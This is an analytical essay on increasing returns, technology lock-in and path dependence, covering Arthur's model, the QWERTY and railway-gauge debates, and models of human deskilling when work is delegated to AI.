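In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, Arthur (1996) names three sources of increasing returns in high technology. The first is up-front cost. The first disk of Windows cost Microsoft $50 million and each later one cost $3, so the cost per copy fell as sales grew. The second is the network effect, in which a product is worth more when many people use compatible products. The third is training, since people who have learned to fly or maintain one make of aircraft need only update their skills for the next version.

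The 1983 paper stresses another source of increasing returns, learning by using. As people adopt a technology, they gain experience with it, and engineers use that experience to build better versions. In a foreword to Arthur's book, Kenneth J. Arrow says that this kind of learning, rather than ordinary economies of scale, is essential to Arthur's approach. The order of events matters because experience accumulates.

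Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the good dam sites. AI probably has both increasing and diminishing returns. A supplier can spread the cost of training a model over more customers, and staff get used to how it behaves, but those customers also compete for the same chips.

### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

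In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each takes whichever technology pays better at that moment and keeps it. Half of them, the R-types, have a natural preference for A, and the other half, the S-types, for B. They arrive in random order. The payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
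| R-type | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| S-type | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, and r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. The other terms represent taste, with a_R larger than b_R and b_S larger than a_S.

At first everyone follows their taste. An S-type gives it up when a_S + s·n_A exceeds b_S + s·n_B, which rearranges to

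n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s.

The right-hand side is the barrier, which is how strongly S-types prefer B divided by the value they get from each earlier adopter. Once A's lead exceeds this barrier, both types choose A, and every new adopter increases the lead. Similarly, R-types switch to B when B's lead exceeds (a_R − b_R) / r.

Between the barriers, A's lead rises by one whenever an R-type arrives and falls by one whenever an S-type does. This is a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on repeated tosses of a fair coin. The barriers are "absorbing" because a walk that reaches one never comes back. With an unlimited supply of adopters, the walk reaches a barrier with probability 1, so a single technology eventually takes every newcomer. If r and s were negative, newcomers would choose whichever technology had fallen well behind. The barriers would then push the walk back, and the market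 would settle at an even split.

### A lead of more than 20

Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example. R-types get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 8 from B, S-types get the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. The barrier is therefore a lead of 2 / 0.1 = 20 adopters, beyond which both types choose the leading technology. If A has 80 adopters and B has 59, an S-type gets 16 from A and 15.9 from B, and chooses A.

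An S-type is indifferent at a lead of exactly 20. If indifferent people follow their taste, the market locks in at a lead of 21. A market that starts with neither technology ahead takes 21² = 441 adopters on average to get there. Half of such markets lock in before roughly the 335th adopter, but about 8% are still open after 1,000.

Weaker returns greatly delay lock-in, because the average time to reach it grows with the square of the barrier. If each earlier adopter added 0.05, lock-in would take 1,681 adopters on average, and at 0.01 it would take 40,401. A real market might run out of adopters first. *Competing Technologies* (2010) simulated 10,000 adopters and found that lock-in often did not occur when the returns were halved to 0.005. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains from learning eventually level off.

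### What follows from the barrier

Arthur concludes that markets with increasing returns may settle on the worse technology, and that small corrections may stop working. He also concludes that minor events can decide which technology wins, and that nobody can predict the winner from tastes and costs alone.

The possible inefficiency is easiest to see in a variant that Puffert takes from Arthur. Everyone now has the same tastes. A pays 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and B pays 4 plus 0.3. The first person compares 10 with 4 and takes A, which makes A slightly better for the next person, and B never gets started. Had the first 100 people all taken B, they would have earned 1,885 between them instead of 1,495. But the first 30 would have been worse off, and nobody in the model can compensate them for going first. (Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a far-sighted supplier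 of B would do so, which is partly a question about real cases.)

Small events make the outcome unpredictable. In the example with two types, an observer who knows everyone's payoffs but not the order in which people will arrive can be sure that one technology will win, but gives each an even chance at the start. If A leads by ten, its chance of winning is 31 in 42, or 74%. Each arrival before lock-in changes that chance by 1 in 42, however early or late it comes. With constant or diminishing returns, the effects of arrival order average out as the market grows.

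Chance largely decides the winner only when tastes are almost evenly balanced. If 51% of arrivals are R-types, A wins about 70% of the time. At 55%, it wins more than 98% of the time. Lock-in still happens with a less even split, and the minority still ends up with a technology it would not have chosen.

### Why small corrections stop working

Arthur calls a market flexible if a very small change in payoffs at any stage can still alter someone's later choice. Increasing returns remove this flexibility. Once A's lead has passed 20, an S-type will choose B only if paid more than 0.1 times the lead, minus 2, and an R-type only if paid more than 0.1 times the lead, plus 2. As long as nobody pays, each newcomer chooses A and raises both amounts by 0.1.

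The last column below gives the average total cost of paying each newcomer just enough to choose B until A's lead falls back to 20.

| A's lead | Payment to win an S-type | Payment to win an R-type | Total cost of cutting the lead to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 2 |
| 50 | 3 | 7 | 107 |
| 100 | 8 | 12 | 484 |
| 500 | 48 | 52 | 12,504 |

When A's lead grows fivefold, from 100 to 500, the cost grows about 26-fold. Paying it only gives B a chance of winning, and that chance is 1 in 42 if A is still ahead by 20.

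Early action is far cheaper. Paying 0.5 to everyone who chooses B, starting with the first adopter, moves both barriers in B's favour and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 62%, at an average total cost of a little over 100. The same payment offered when A leads by 100 would change nobody's choice. Arthur therefore advises governments that have a clear favourite to tilt the process at the start, but adds that it may be hard to find out early what a technology will eventually be worth.

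Increasing returns are a problem for incrementalism, which relies on small corrections. In Arthur's model, small corrections work while there is little evidence about which technology is better. By the time there is enough evidence to tell, the correction has to be large. Arthur warns that large corrections are risky because a subsidy big enough to revive the losing technology may drive out the winner.

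Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, report that simulated lock-ins usually survive even when the strength of the returns changes by orders of magnitude. A large lead in adopters may explain why. In the worked example, when A has 5,000 adopters and B has 200, an S-type gets a payoff of 508 from A and 30 from B. If each adopter added only a tenth as much to A's payoff, the S-type would still get 58 from A, more than the 30 from B.

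Dolfsma and Leydesdorff argue that breaking out of lock-in takes a third force besides the market and the technology, such as political decision making. Their argument is mathematical, and they do not test it on cases. They add that political institutions can themselves become locked in with a technology. A ministry that runs on the same AI system as the offices it oversees may be unable to make them stop using it.

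### Which assumptions fit AI?

Arthur's adopters never switch, cannot wait and do not look ahead. Nobody owns the technologies, so nobody can set their price or promote them.

The assumption that people never switch is wrong for many users of AI models. Someone who drafts letters with one chatbot can try another within minutes. But easy switching alone does not prevent lock-in. Suppose 500 people use A, half of each type, and the payoffs depend on how many people use each technology now. An S-type gets about 58 from A and would get about 10 by switching to B alone. Even if all 250 S-types switched together, they would get only about 35 each. The letter writer avoids lock-in because a chatbot's usefulness for drafting letters hardly depends on how many other people use it. In Arthur's terms, r is close to zero.

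Organisations take much longer to change how they work than to replace a model. The benefits office could replace its language model fairly soon, but it has arranged its files, jobs and training around having one. Arthur's model therefore fits better if A stands for work organised around AI and B for work organised around people. Each office that chooses A could then make B harder for the rest. For example, software firms might stop supporting manual procedures, and colleges might drop the course in assessing claims. An office that would prefer to keep its caseworkers may then find nobody to recruit. On this reading, increasing returns are more likely to cause function lock-in than vendor lock-in. The size of r for offices like this one has to be measured and can't be inferred from high adoption alone.

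Puffert describes another obstacle, technical interrelatedness. Railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so each new piece has to fit the old ones, and a track gauge outlasts every piece of equipment built for it. Similarly, when an office renews its AI tools one at a time, each purchase is small and replaceable but has to fit an arrangement that nobody is reconsidering.

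Most organisations can put off adopting AI and learn from those that went first, but they lose some of this freedom when staff leave. An office with eight retirements in one year has to recruit or automate, much as the adopters in Arthur's model have to choose when their old equipment fails.

People who judge AI by how well it has worked so far can fairly be said to lack foresight. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models delegation in the same way. More foresight might not help. The 1989 article finds that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely, because people who expect technology A to win have a reason to choose it now.

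AI differs most from the increasing-returns model in its ownership. A supplier can gain an early lead by giving its product away. In Arthur's example, Netscape did this with its web browser and won 70% of the market. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that releasing downloadable weights and offering access only through the supplier are already steering AI development in different ways. A supplier can raise the price of access to its own servers, but it cannot take back a downloaded copy.

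Arthur later wrote that lock-in is "not forever". It lasts as long as one wave of technology, and a newcomer often has to be two or three times better in price, speed or convenience to displace a locked-in rival. New AI models arrive so often that one supplier's lead may be short. This is less reassuring for an office that has reorganised its work around AI, because each new model may suit the new way of working better than the old way.

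Increasing returns do not always favour more AI. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) models doctors' adoption of health AI and finds two stable outcomes, in which doctors all adopt the technology either fully or only in part. Most starting points lead to partial adoption, and shared norms among doctors can keep them there independently of their individual incentives. The paper's recommendation, similar to Arthur's, is to concentrate subsidies on getting a group past the threshold for full adoption rather than spread them over everyone.

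### When adoption lowers quality

In Arthur's basic model, adoption can only improve a technology. Hila alters this for AI. People either check what an AI system produces or delegate with little checking, and when n people delegate, each gets

U(n) = P(n) / C + r·n.

P is the quality of the results, C is the effort they take, and r·n is Arthur's gain from doing as others do. Delegating saves effort, so C is low and the payoff starts high. But once adoption passes a threshold, P falls, because undetected errors spread and people become worse at judging results. (Hila's explanation allows quality to rise at first, although the condition printed with the formula has it falling from the first user.)

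Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 1, r is 0.1, and quality is 10 for up to 100 users, then falls by 0.05 with each additional user. The payoff is 10 + 10 = 20 at 100 users and 5 + 20 = 25 at 200, so everyone who delegates is better off even though quality has halved. If quality instead fell by 0.15 per additional user, the payoff would fall to 17.5 at 150 users, and people might go back to checking. The outcome depends on whether r is larger than the quality lost per unit of effort with each additional user. Hila estimates neither and gives no matching formula for people who check, so no one can calculate a barrier from this model as they can from Arthur's.

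Hila also describes how individuals come to delegate to AI. People adjust their habits according to how much they trust the system, how many errors they notice and how tiresome checking is. Those who care most about output come to accept results by default, since mistakes are hard to notice in fluent text. Careful users then do the same, because they are at a disadvantage once most others delegate.

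That last step works like Arthur's barrier because the best choice changes once enough people have moved. But Hila's formal game is a prisoner's dilemma, so a user would gain by being careless even if everyone else were careful. If the problem is a barrier, a large enough group that returned to checking could keep it up on its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, its members would always be tempted to stop checking, so the disclosure rules, audits and penalties that Hila discusses would have to stay in force.

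Universal delegation follows from the payoffs in this game, but Hila assumes those payoffs, the fall in quality and its threshold, and offers no simulation or data for them. Hila also does not treat the result as inevitable. A lasting minority who insist on checking could keep delegation from becoming universal. Lock-in could also break down if errors multiplied until nobody could tell good work from bad. People would then have strong reason to start checking again, but on Hila's assumptions they would have become worse at it.

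## Do the famous cases of technology lock-in stand up?

In Arthur's model, a market can settle on a worse technology and stay there. Economists have argued since 1985 about whether any real market has done this, mostly over the same few cases: the typewriter keyboard, the video recorder, the nuclear reactor and the width of railway track. They disagree about the facts and about what would count as a failure.

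### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis sort claims about path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice puts people on a path that is costly to leave, but the path is as good as any other. For example, a factory may run on one power system for decades because its owners chose it with those decades in mind. In the second degree, people choose sensibly given what they know, but by the time they learn that another path would have been better, changing is expensive. In the third degree, the outcome is bad and people could have avoided it, or could still fix it, because somebody knew of a better alternative within reach.

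The benefits office's dependence on the AI system could be of any of the three degrees. It is first-degree if the system decides simple claims better than caseworkers did, and at a fair price. It is second-degree if nobody could have foreseen that the supplier would triple its price. It is third-degree if the manager had a retirement forecast in year five but didn't keep the trainee intake open, even though doing so would have cost less than it was worth.

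Liebowitz and Margolis hold that only the third degree is a failure. They compare an outcome with the alternatives people could have reached, and nobody can act on knowledge that doesn't exist yet, so they consider a second-degree outcome regrettable but not inefficient. They also count the effort of organising a switch as a cost. If moving everyone to a better standard would cost more than the improvement is worth, they think people are right to keep the old one. In their view, a critic who wants to prove that a market has failed must name a remedy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of administering it.

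They expect such cases to be rare because somebody could profit by correcting them. In Arthur's example with identical tastes, A is better for the first adopter but B is better in the long run. A company that owned B could pay the first 20 adopters just enough to match what A offers. The first would need 6, the second 5.7 and the twentieth 0.3, for a total of 63. After that, B would attract people without payments, and the company could charge for it. A's owner might offer payments too, but 100 adopters together gain 390 more from B than from A, so B's owner could afford to pay more.

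The economic historian Paul David, whose article on the typewriter started the dispute, finds this reasoning circular. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he objects that it rules out market failure by assuming that markets would correct any failure. His objection is fair against anyone who takes the argument as proof, but Liebowitz and Margolis themselves accept that the question is empirical.

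### The keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the standard keyboard layout to a mechanical fault. Early typewriters struck the paper with metal arms called typebars, which jammed when a typist hit certain keys in quick succession. Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the letters by trial and error to reduce the jams, and Remington took over the machine in 1873. By the start of the 1880s, the United States had only about 5,000 typewriters with this layout, and rivals were designing machines that had no typebars to jam. Some of these had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, which are enough to type over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

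David's explanation is that touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s, was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the keyboard they expected to find in offices. Because it was cheaper to change a keyboard than to retrain typists, manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

That explains how QWERTY could have won without being the best layout. David also wrote that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a rival layout designed by August Dvorak. The gain in speed reportedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

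*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. *Typing Errors*, their shorter account in Reason (1996), describes a Navy experiment in which fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%. Eighteen who took further training on QWERTY gained 28%. But the Navy measured the Dvorak group's starting speed by its first test and the QWERTY group's by the average of its first four, over which that group had already improved. This alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak, who owned the patent on the keyboard, reportedly conducted the experiment himself.

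In the 1950s Earle Strong ran a more careful study for the General Services Administration, a US federal agency. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. According to a post in the forum thread *Was the QWERTY keyboard purposely designed to slow typists?*, Dvorak's supporters reply that Strong was biased too and destroyed his raw data. The charge is partisan and second-hand, but it is a reason not to rely on his study alone.

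Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, points out that in three of the studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite, Dvorak typists were faster, by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. Kay argues that even an advantage this small should win in open competition unless something prevents it.

Both sides could be right. Suppose the Dvorak layout is 5% faster and retraining takes 100 hours. A typist would need to type for about 2,100 hours to make up the time spent retraining. That is about a year for a full-time typist, and over eight years for someone who types for an hour each working day. Most people who know QWERTY would be sensible to keep it, even if everyone would be slightly better off if earlier generations had learned another layout.

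How QWERTY won is less clear. Liebowitz and Margolis found newspaper reports from 1888 and 1889 of very fast typists on other keyboards, one of whom managed 126 words a minute. These reports refute the popular story that a single contest in Cincinnati decided the matter. Puffert observes that they largely don't affect David's account of typing instruction, because neither side has established how much training the rival manufacturers provided. Kay adds that the layout was about as good a solution to jamming as its designers could have found in 1873. QWERTY therefore looks like second-degree path dependence at most. It solved a problem that later disappeared, and it may still slow typists a little.

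Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in experimentally and found no case of participants staying with an inferior product over time. They concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. An experiment like theirs can test whether people agree on the better of two products, but not whether they could recover a skill they stopped using ten years earlier.

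### Video recorders and reactors

The critics have a much stronger argument in the second case, the popular story that the video format VHS defeated a better one, Sony's Betamax. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the difference that mattered was cassette size. Sony's small cassette at first held an hour of tape, while the larger VHS cassette held two. The American company RCA wanted a machine that could record whole football games, and in the summer of 1977 it brought out a VHS machine that recorded for four hours and cost $1,000. Zenith cut the price of its Betamax machine to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by mid-1979 it led by more than two to one in the United States. The magazine Consumer Reports compared picture quality four times, preferring VHS twice and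 Betamax once, and finding no difference once.

Increasing returns did play a part. Puffert describes research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Film rental shops later drove Betamax out of the market by stocking more titles on VHS, the more common format. The market therefore locked in to a format that suited most buyers at least as well as Betamax, which is first-degree path dependence. Sony's two-year lead did not protect Betamax, because most households had not yet bought a recorder.

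The evidence on nuclear reactors is harder to interpret. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled with ordinary water. Robin Cowan argued in 1990 that this design became dominant because of the Cold War. In Puffert's summary, the US government hurriedly adapted a submarine reactor for civilian use because it cared more about demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear technology than about finding the most efficient design. Engineers then learned so much about light water that it remained the sensible choice for each new plant. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how naval officer Hyman Rickover's team adapted a ship's reactor for the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and had it running in less than four years. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* notes that gas-cooled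 reactors at first seemed likely to dominate, and agrees with Cowan that the reasons for choosing light water were largely not technical.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) gives a simpler reason. The government built experimental and demonstration reactors of several kinds, and light water proved the most economical and reliable. But the Navy had already spent heavily on developing light water, so both accounts would predict its good results. Choosing between them would require knowing how well gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors would work today if they had received the same money and attention. Liebowitz and Margolis call such claims "hypothetical path dependence" and point out that nobody can prove or refute them.

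The same difficulty will affect any late comparison between AI and people. In year nine, the benefits office might test its system against its caseworkers and find the system better at simple claims. By then the system will have had years of corrections and upgrades, while the caseworkers will not have handled a simple claim since year five. The manager could correctly conclude from the test that the system was now better, but not that the office had been right to stop training people.

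### Railway gauges and coal wagons

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is the clearest case of a technical choice lasting after the reasons for it have gone. More than half the world's railways use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because the engineer George Stephenson used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. He had already worked with it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches for the same line. Puffert reports that many engineers today would prefer a wider gauge if they were starting over, but don't think the gain would justify the cost of conversion.

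The variety of railway gauges has done more harm than the choice of any one of them. North America had six in common use by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina each still have three regional standards. Many early builders laid track for local traffic and did not foresee that their lines would meet. Puffert attributes the resulting waste mainly to this lack of foresight, not to market failure, which makes it an expensive case of second-degree path dependence. Spain's gauge differs from France's, and the estimated $5 billion cost has deterred Spain from converting.

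Britain's coal wagons come closest to the third degree. Until the middle of the twentieth century, the railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons. Research by Peter Scott, which Puffert describes, suggests that larger modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% on the investment. But the mines owned many of the old wagons, and regulations required a railway to carry them at set rates or pay the owners heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. Operators replaced them only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

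Va Nee Van Vleck defends the small wagons, arguing that they delivered coal in quantities customers could use and spared them road haulage. Scott replies that few customers benefited from this. Liebowitz and Margolis, writing before Scott's reply, find Van Vleck convincing. Even if Scott is right, the case passes Liebowitz and Margolis's test only if the savings from larger wagons would have exceeded the cost of changing the ownership rules, which Scott did not examine. Even without that comparison, Scott's account, if correct, is a good explanation of why Britain kept bad wagons for decades.

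### How people have undone a standard

People have sometimes reversed an entrenched standard quickly. In early 1886 most railways in the American South still used a five-foot gauge, while most lines elsewhere in the country used the standard gauge or one very near it. The southern companies agreed in February to change together. Over about 36 hours, starting on 31 May, tens of thousands of workers moved one rail inwards by three inches along more than 11,000 miles of track. They had spent the spring preparing, by driving spikes for the new position and altering the wheels of engines and wagons.

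Sweden took longer to switch sides of the road. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to keep driving on the left. Parliament decided in 1963 to change anyway, and traffic moved to the right at five in the morning on 3 September 1967. The government kept most private cars off the roads for some hours around the change. The four years of preparation, which included new signs, junctions and buses, cost about 628 million kronor, or roughly $120 million at the time.

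In both cases everyone knew the date of the change and the standard they were changing to. The southern railways were joining an existing network, and Sweden's neighbours already drove on the right. Sweden was helped by having a single authority, a parliament that could overrule even the voters, but the American railways managed with an agreement among separate companies. Each company had good reason to keep to the agreement, because leaving its track at five feet would have cut it off from neighbouring lines. Nationalisation similarly helped with the coal wagons, because the same owner then bore the costs and received the savings.

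Authority to order a change is not enough when the physical work costs too much. Spain's government could choose a date and a gauge tomorrow, but it would still have to pay for the conversion. The successful reversals also did not require anyone to recover a lost ability. Track workers already knew how to lay rails, and Swedish drivers, who had to change a habit, still knew how to drive.

### Why the second degree still matters

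Most of these cases belong to the first or second degree, and none is a clear example of the third. Liebowitz and Margolis have a strong case on whether markets waste opportunities that people know about. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replies that this was never his main question. To David, path dependence means that a process cannot shake off its history, and such a process may or may not be inefficient. Puffert also thinks it is a mistake to dismiss the second degree, since it can cause large losses even when people look ahead as well as they can.

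The second degree is more serious for incrementalism because it involves no avoidable mistake that better review could prevent. Lindblom's method relies on later correction, so it fails when people discover an error only after changing course has become hard, even if every step was reasonable.

Liebowitz and Margolis could answer that no other method would have done better, because no method can use information that nobody has. The benefits office indeed could not have known that its supplier would triple the price in year nine. But it could have known that prices, software and laws change over ten years, and that some change might make it want its caseworkers back. If keeping a few trainees would have been worth the money as protection against surprises in general, then the office passed up a feasible improvement, and its loss is third-degree rather than second-degree. David's view of policy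 also supports keeping options open, because he thinks governments should ask whether now is the time to act in a particular market. Before a standard is established, a government may do better to preserve the alternatives than to choose one.

The argument from profit is also weaker for governments than for firms. In a 1998 encyclopedia entry, Liebowitz and Margolis are confident only about markets and concede that poor arrangements elsewhere "might have considerable permanence". In a market, someone who sees a better arrangement can offer it for sale. But disability claimants cannot take their claims to a rival office with more caseworkers, and no entrepreneur earns anything by rebuilding the staff of the existing office.

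### What the cases can tell us about AI

We cannot tell from these cases how often lock-in happens, because economists chose them for making good stories and neither side of the debate drew a sample that could settle the question. Each side has mostly argued over the other's examples. David believed there were many more cases like QWERTY that historians had not yet found, while Liebowitz and Margolis took the weakness of the best-known cases as a sign that there are few.

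The famous cases are more useful for showing what makes a reversal hard. Contracts and property rights can block a change that would pay for itself, as they did with the coal wagons. An AI supplier that owns an agency's data or workflows could be in a similar position to the mine owners. When nobody wants to move first, a shared date can solve the problem, as it did when the southern railways ended their isolation. A government could likewise set a date for all its offices to move to a common data format, which would loosen vendor lock-in.

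But nearly all these cases concern a choice between rival standards, and people could do the job under either one. Households could record films on VHS or Betamax, and a typist who regretted learning QWERTY could still type. When an office delegates work to AI, the alternative is a group of people who retire, take other jobs or get out of practice. QWERTY is the closest of the old cases because it depended on human skill, but so many people had that skill that manufacturers had to build around it. In function lock-in, the skill has become scarce. Even if a ministry with full legal authority and a known procedure announced that people would decide all simple claims from the first of January, the benefits office would still have only eleven caseworkers. Evidence about this kind of scarcity has to come from studies of people who rely on AI and from organisations that have tried to stop using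 it.

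## Does relying on AI wear away the ability to work without it?

In year nine the benefits office needs about thirty more people who can decide a claim on their own. Reliance on AI could have caused this shortage by letting experienced caseworkers get out of practice, which writers on medicine call deskilling, or by keeping new ones from ever learning, which they call never-skilling. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* also describes mis-skilling, in which people absorb an AI system's errors as if they were sound judgement. Unlike someone who is out of practice, someone who never learned has no earlier skill to recover, so they need a teacher and have to start from the beginning.

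### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi model one person who faces many similar tasks and delegates some to AI. The person's skill, s, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. Delegation, p, is the share of tasks that go to the AI. The AI's skill, a, stays fixed.

Skill grows with practice and decays with delegation:

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δ·p·s]

The first term in the square brackets is practice, which adds the most skill when the person does nearly everything alone and still has a lot to learn. The second term is decay, which removes the most skill when the person delegates heavily and has a lot to lose. Δ sets how fast unused skill decays, and the factor s(1 − s) slows all change when s is near 0 or 1.

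Delegation rises when the AI does better than the person and falls when it does worse:

rate of change of p = κ·p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − s)² measures how far the person's work falls short of perfect, and (1 − a)² measures the same for the AI. The parameter κ sets how quickly the person's habits respond to the difference.

Under the first equation alone, a person can recover lost skill. If Δ is 2, someone who always delegates half the work settles at a skill of one third, and climbs back towards 1 after giving up AI. Combining the two equations creates a trap. A person who delegates more practises less and loses skill, which makes the AI look better by comparison, so the person delegates still more.

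Together the equations have two stable outcomes. The person either reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or loses all skill and delegates everything. Between them is a tipping point at which neither number changes. There the person is exactly as skilled as the AI, so habits stay put, and practice exactly offsets decay, which happens when

p = (1 − a) / (1 − a + Δ·a).

In the default case, where AI skill is 0.5 and the decay rate is 2, the tipping point is at a skill of 0.5 and 33% delegation.

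The boundary between the two outcomes is a curve through that point. It slopes upwards because a more skilled person can delegate more and still recover. With the default κ of 3, the numerical solution puts the boundary at about 24% delegation for a person with a skill of 0.4 and about 43% for a skill of 0.6. A person with a skill of 0.6 who delegates half the work is better than the AI and is already cutting back, but loses skill faster than the habit fades. Once their skill drops below 0.5, the AI looks better and delegation climbs towards 100%. If the same person had started at 40%, they would have cut back in time.

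In the model, anyone with a little skill left can still recover by deciding to work alone, but it may take a long time. In the default case, someone who delegates everything falls from a skill of 0.9 to 0.5 in about 1.5 units of time, and then needs about 10 units of full-time practice to regain what they lost. The units have no fixed length. Huang and Vishnoi chose the shape of the equations partly because it is convenient to analyse, so the gap between the two times is not evidence about real learners. Experiments are needed to measure how fast people lose and regain a skill.

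### Why better AI makes dependence more likely

If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the tipping point moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of 11%. A person with a skill of 0.6 used to outperform the AI and so delegated less over time, but now does worse than the AI and delegates more. To reverse this, the person has to reach a skill of 0.8, where there is little left to learn and a lot to forget, so even a small amount of delegation cancels out the practice. The delegation boundary for this person drops from 43% to about 5%.

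The table extends the default case to even better AI. The third column shows how long a learner with a skill of 0.4 would have to work alone to overtake the AI. The last column shows the shortfall in the work of someone who ends up delegating everything.

| AI's skill | Delegation at the tipping point | Time to overtake the AI unaided | Shortfall when the AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.7 | 0.25 |
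| 0.8 | 11% | 5.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 22 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 103 | 0.0001 |

Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, a person who starts out less skilled than the AI and uses it will eventually do worse work than if they had never had it. The proof depends on the unaided learner eventually overtaking the AI, which always happens in the model because practice raises the learner's skill towards 1 while the AI's skill stays below 1. But overtaking the AI may take longer than a working life. If one unit of time were a year, overtaking an AI with a skill of 0.99 would take a century, and real AI systems would improve in the meantime.

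In some fields, such as medicine and mathematics, people who gave up AI today might never catch up with it. *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI that writes medical notes, cites a study in which ChatGPT alone outperformed physicians on the same diagnostic cases. In mathematics, AI systems now prove theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

The same medical study also fits poorly with the second equation. Physicians who could use ChatGPT did no better than those who could not, which suggests that they did not hand over the work even though the AI would have done it better. Huang and Vishnoi account for this in a variant of their model where people misjudge the AI. Underestimating it protects their skill, while overestimating it leads more of them toward dependence.

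### What harm remains if people never catch up

As AI improves, more people in the model become dependent on it, but their dependence harms their work less. With an AI skill of 0.99, almost everyone ends up delegating everything, and the results are nearly perfect as long as the AI is running. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) accepts that losing routine skills looks harmless if AI is always available and reliable, but argues that the loss causes problems where the AI is weak or absent.

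In a small extension of the model, the AI has a skill of 0.95 but is unavailable for one task in twenty. Someone with no skill left has a shortfall of 0.0025 on the nineteen tasks with AI and 1 on the task without it, which averages about 0.052. A person working alone with a skill of 0.8 does better, averaging 0.04. Improving the AI hardly helps, because even a perfect one would leave an average shortfall of 0.05 if it were unavailable as often.

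Losing a skill matters even while the AI is running, because people may need that skill to notice the AI's errors. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study of prescribing in which clinicians who received wrong automated advice abandoned a correct first judgement in about 5% of cases. An office that cannot do the work itself also has little bargaining power when its supplier raises the price. The skill is therefore worth keeping even if people are no better than AI, as long as they can carry on without it and recognise when it goes wrong.

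### Moving the boundary

Huang and Vishnoi analyse three ways of steering more people towards the high-skill outcome. One is to make people count the future loss of skill as a penalty on each task they delegate. For an AI with a skill of 0.8, a penalty of 0.21 makes it exactly as attractive as an AI with a skill of 0.5, which moves the tipping point back to 33% delegation. But people then have to turn down better work today, and in fields where they will never catch up with the AI, only the value of having a fallback can justify that.

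Another option is for someone, such as a teacher, to penalise AI-written work they detect. Even if the teacher caught every case, the penalty in the model would only make an AI with a skill of 0.8 look like one with a skill of about 0.55. An employer who wants staff to use AI would have no reason to impose such a penalty.

People could also cut back on AI faster whenever they find that it has done worse than they would have. This helps only those who are still better than the AI, since the others never get that evidence, so it protects fewer people as AI improves. An employer could instead require some unaided work, even when the AI would do it better.

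People may also learn from the AI's answers while delegating. In a variant of the model where the AI's skill is 0.8 and this learning is as strong as the decay, a person who delegates everything settles at a skill of 0.4 instead of 0. Most of the experiments examine how much real users learn this way, and under what conditions.

### People who are still learning

Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, in four 90-minute sessions according to *The enrichment paradox* (2026). Yao reports that an ordinary chat version raised grades on the practice problems by 48% but lowered grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers also raised practice grades, but did not lower exam grades.

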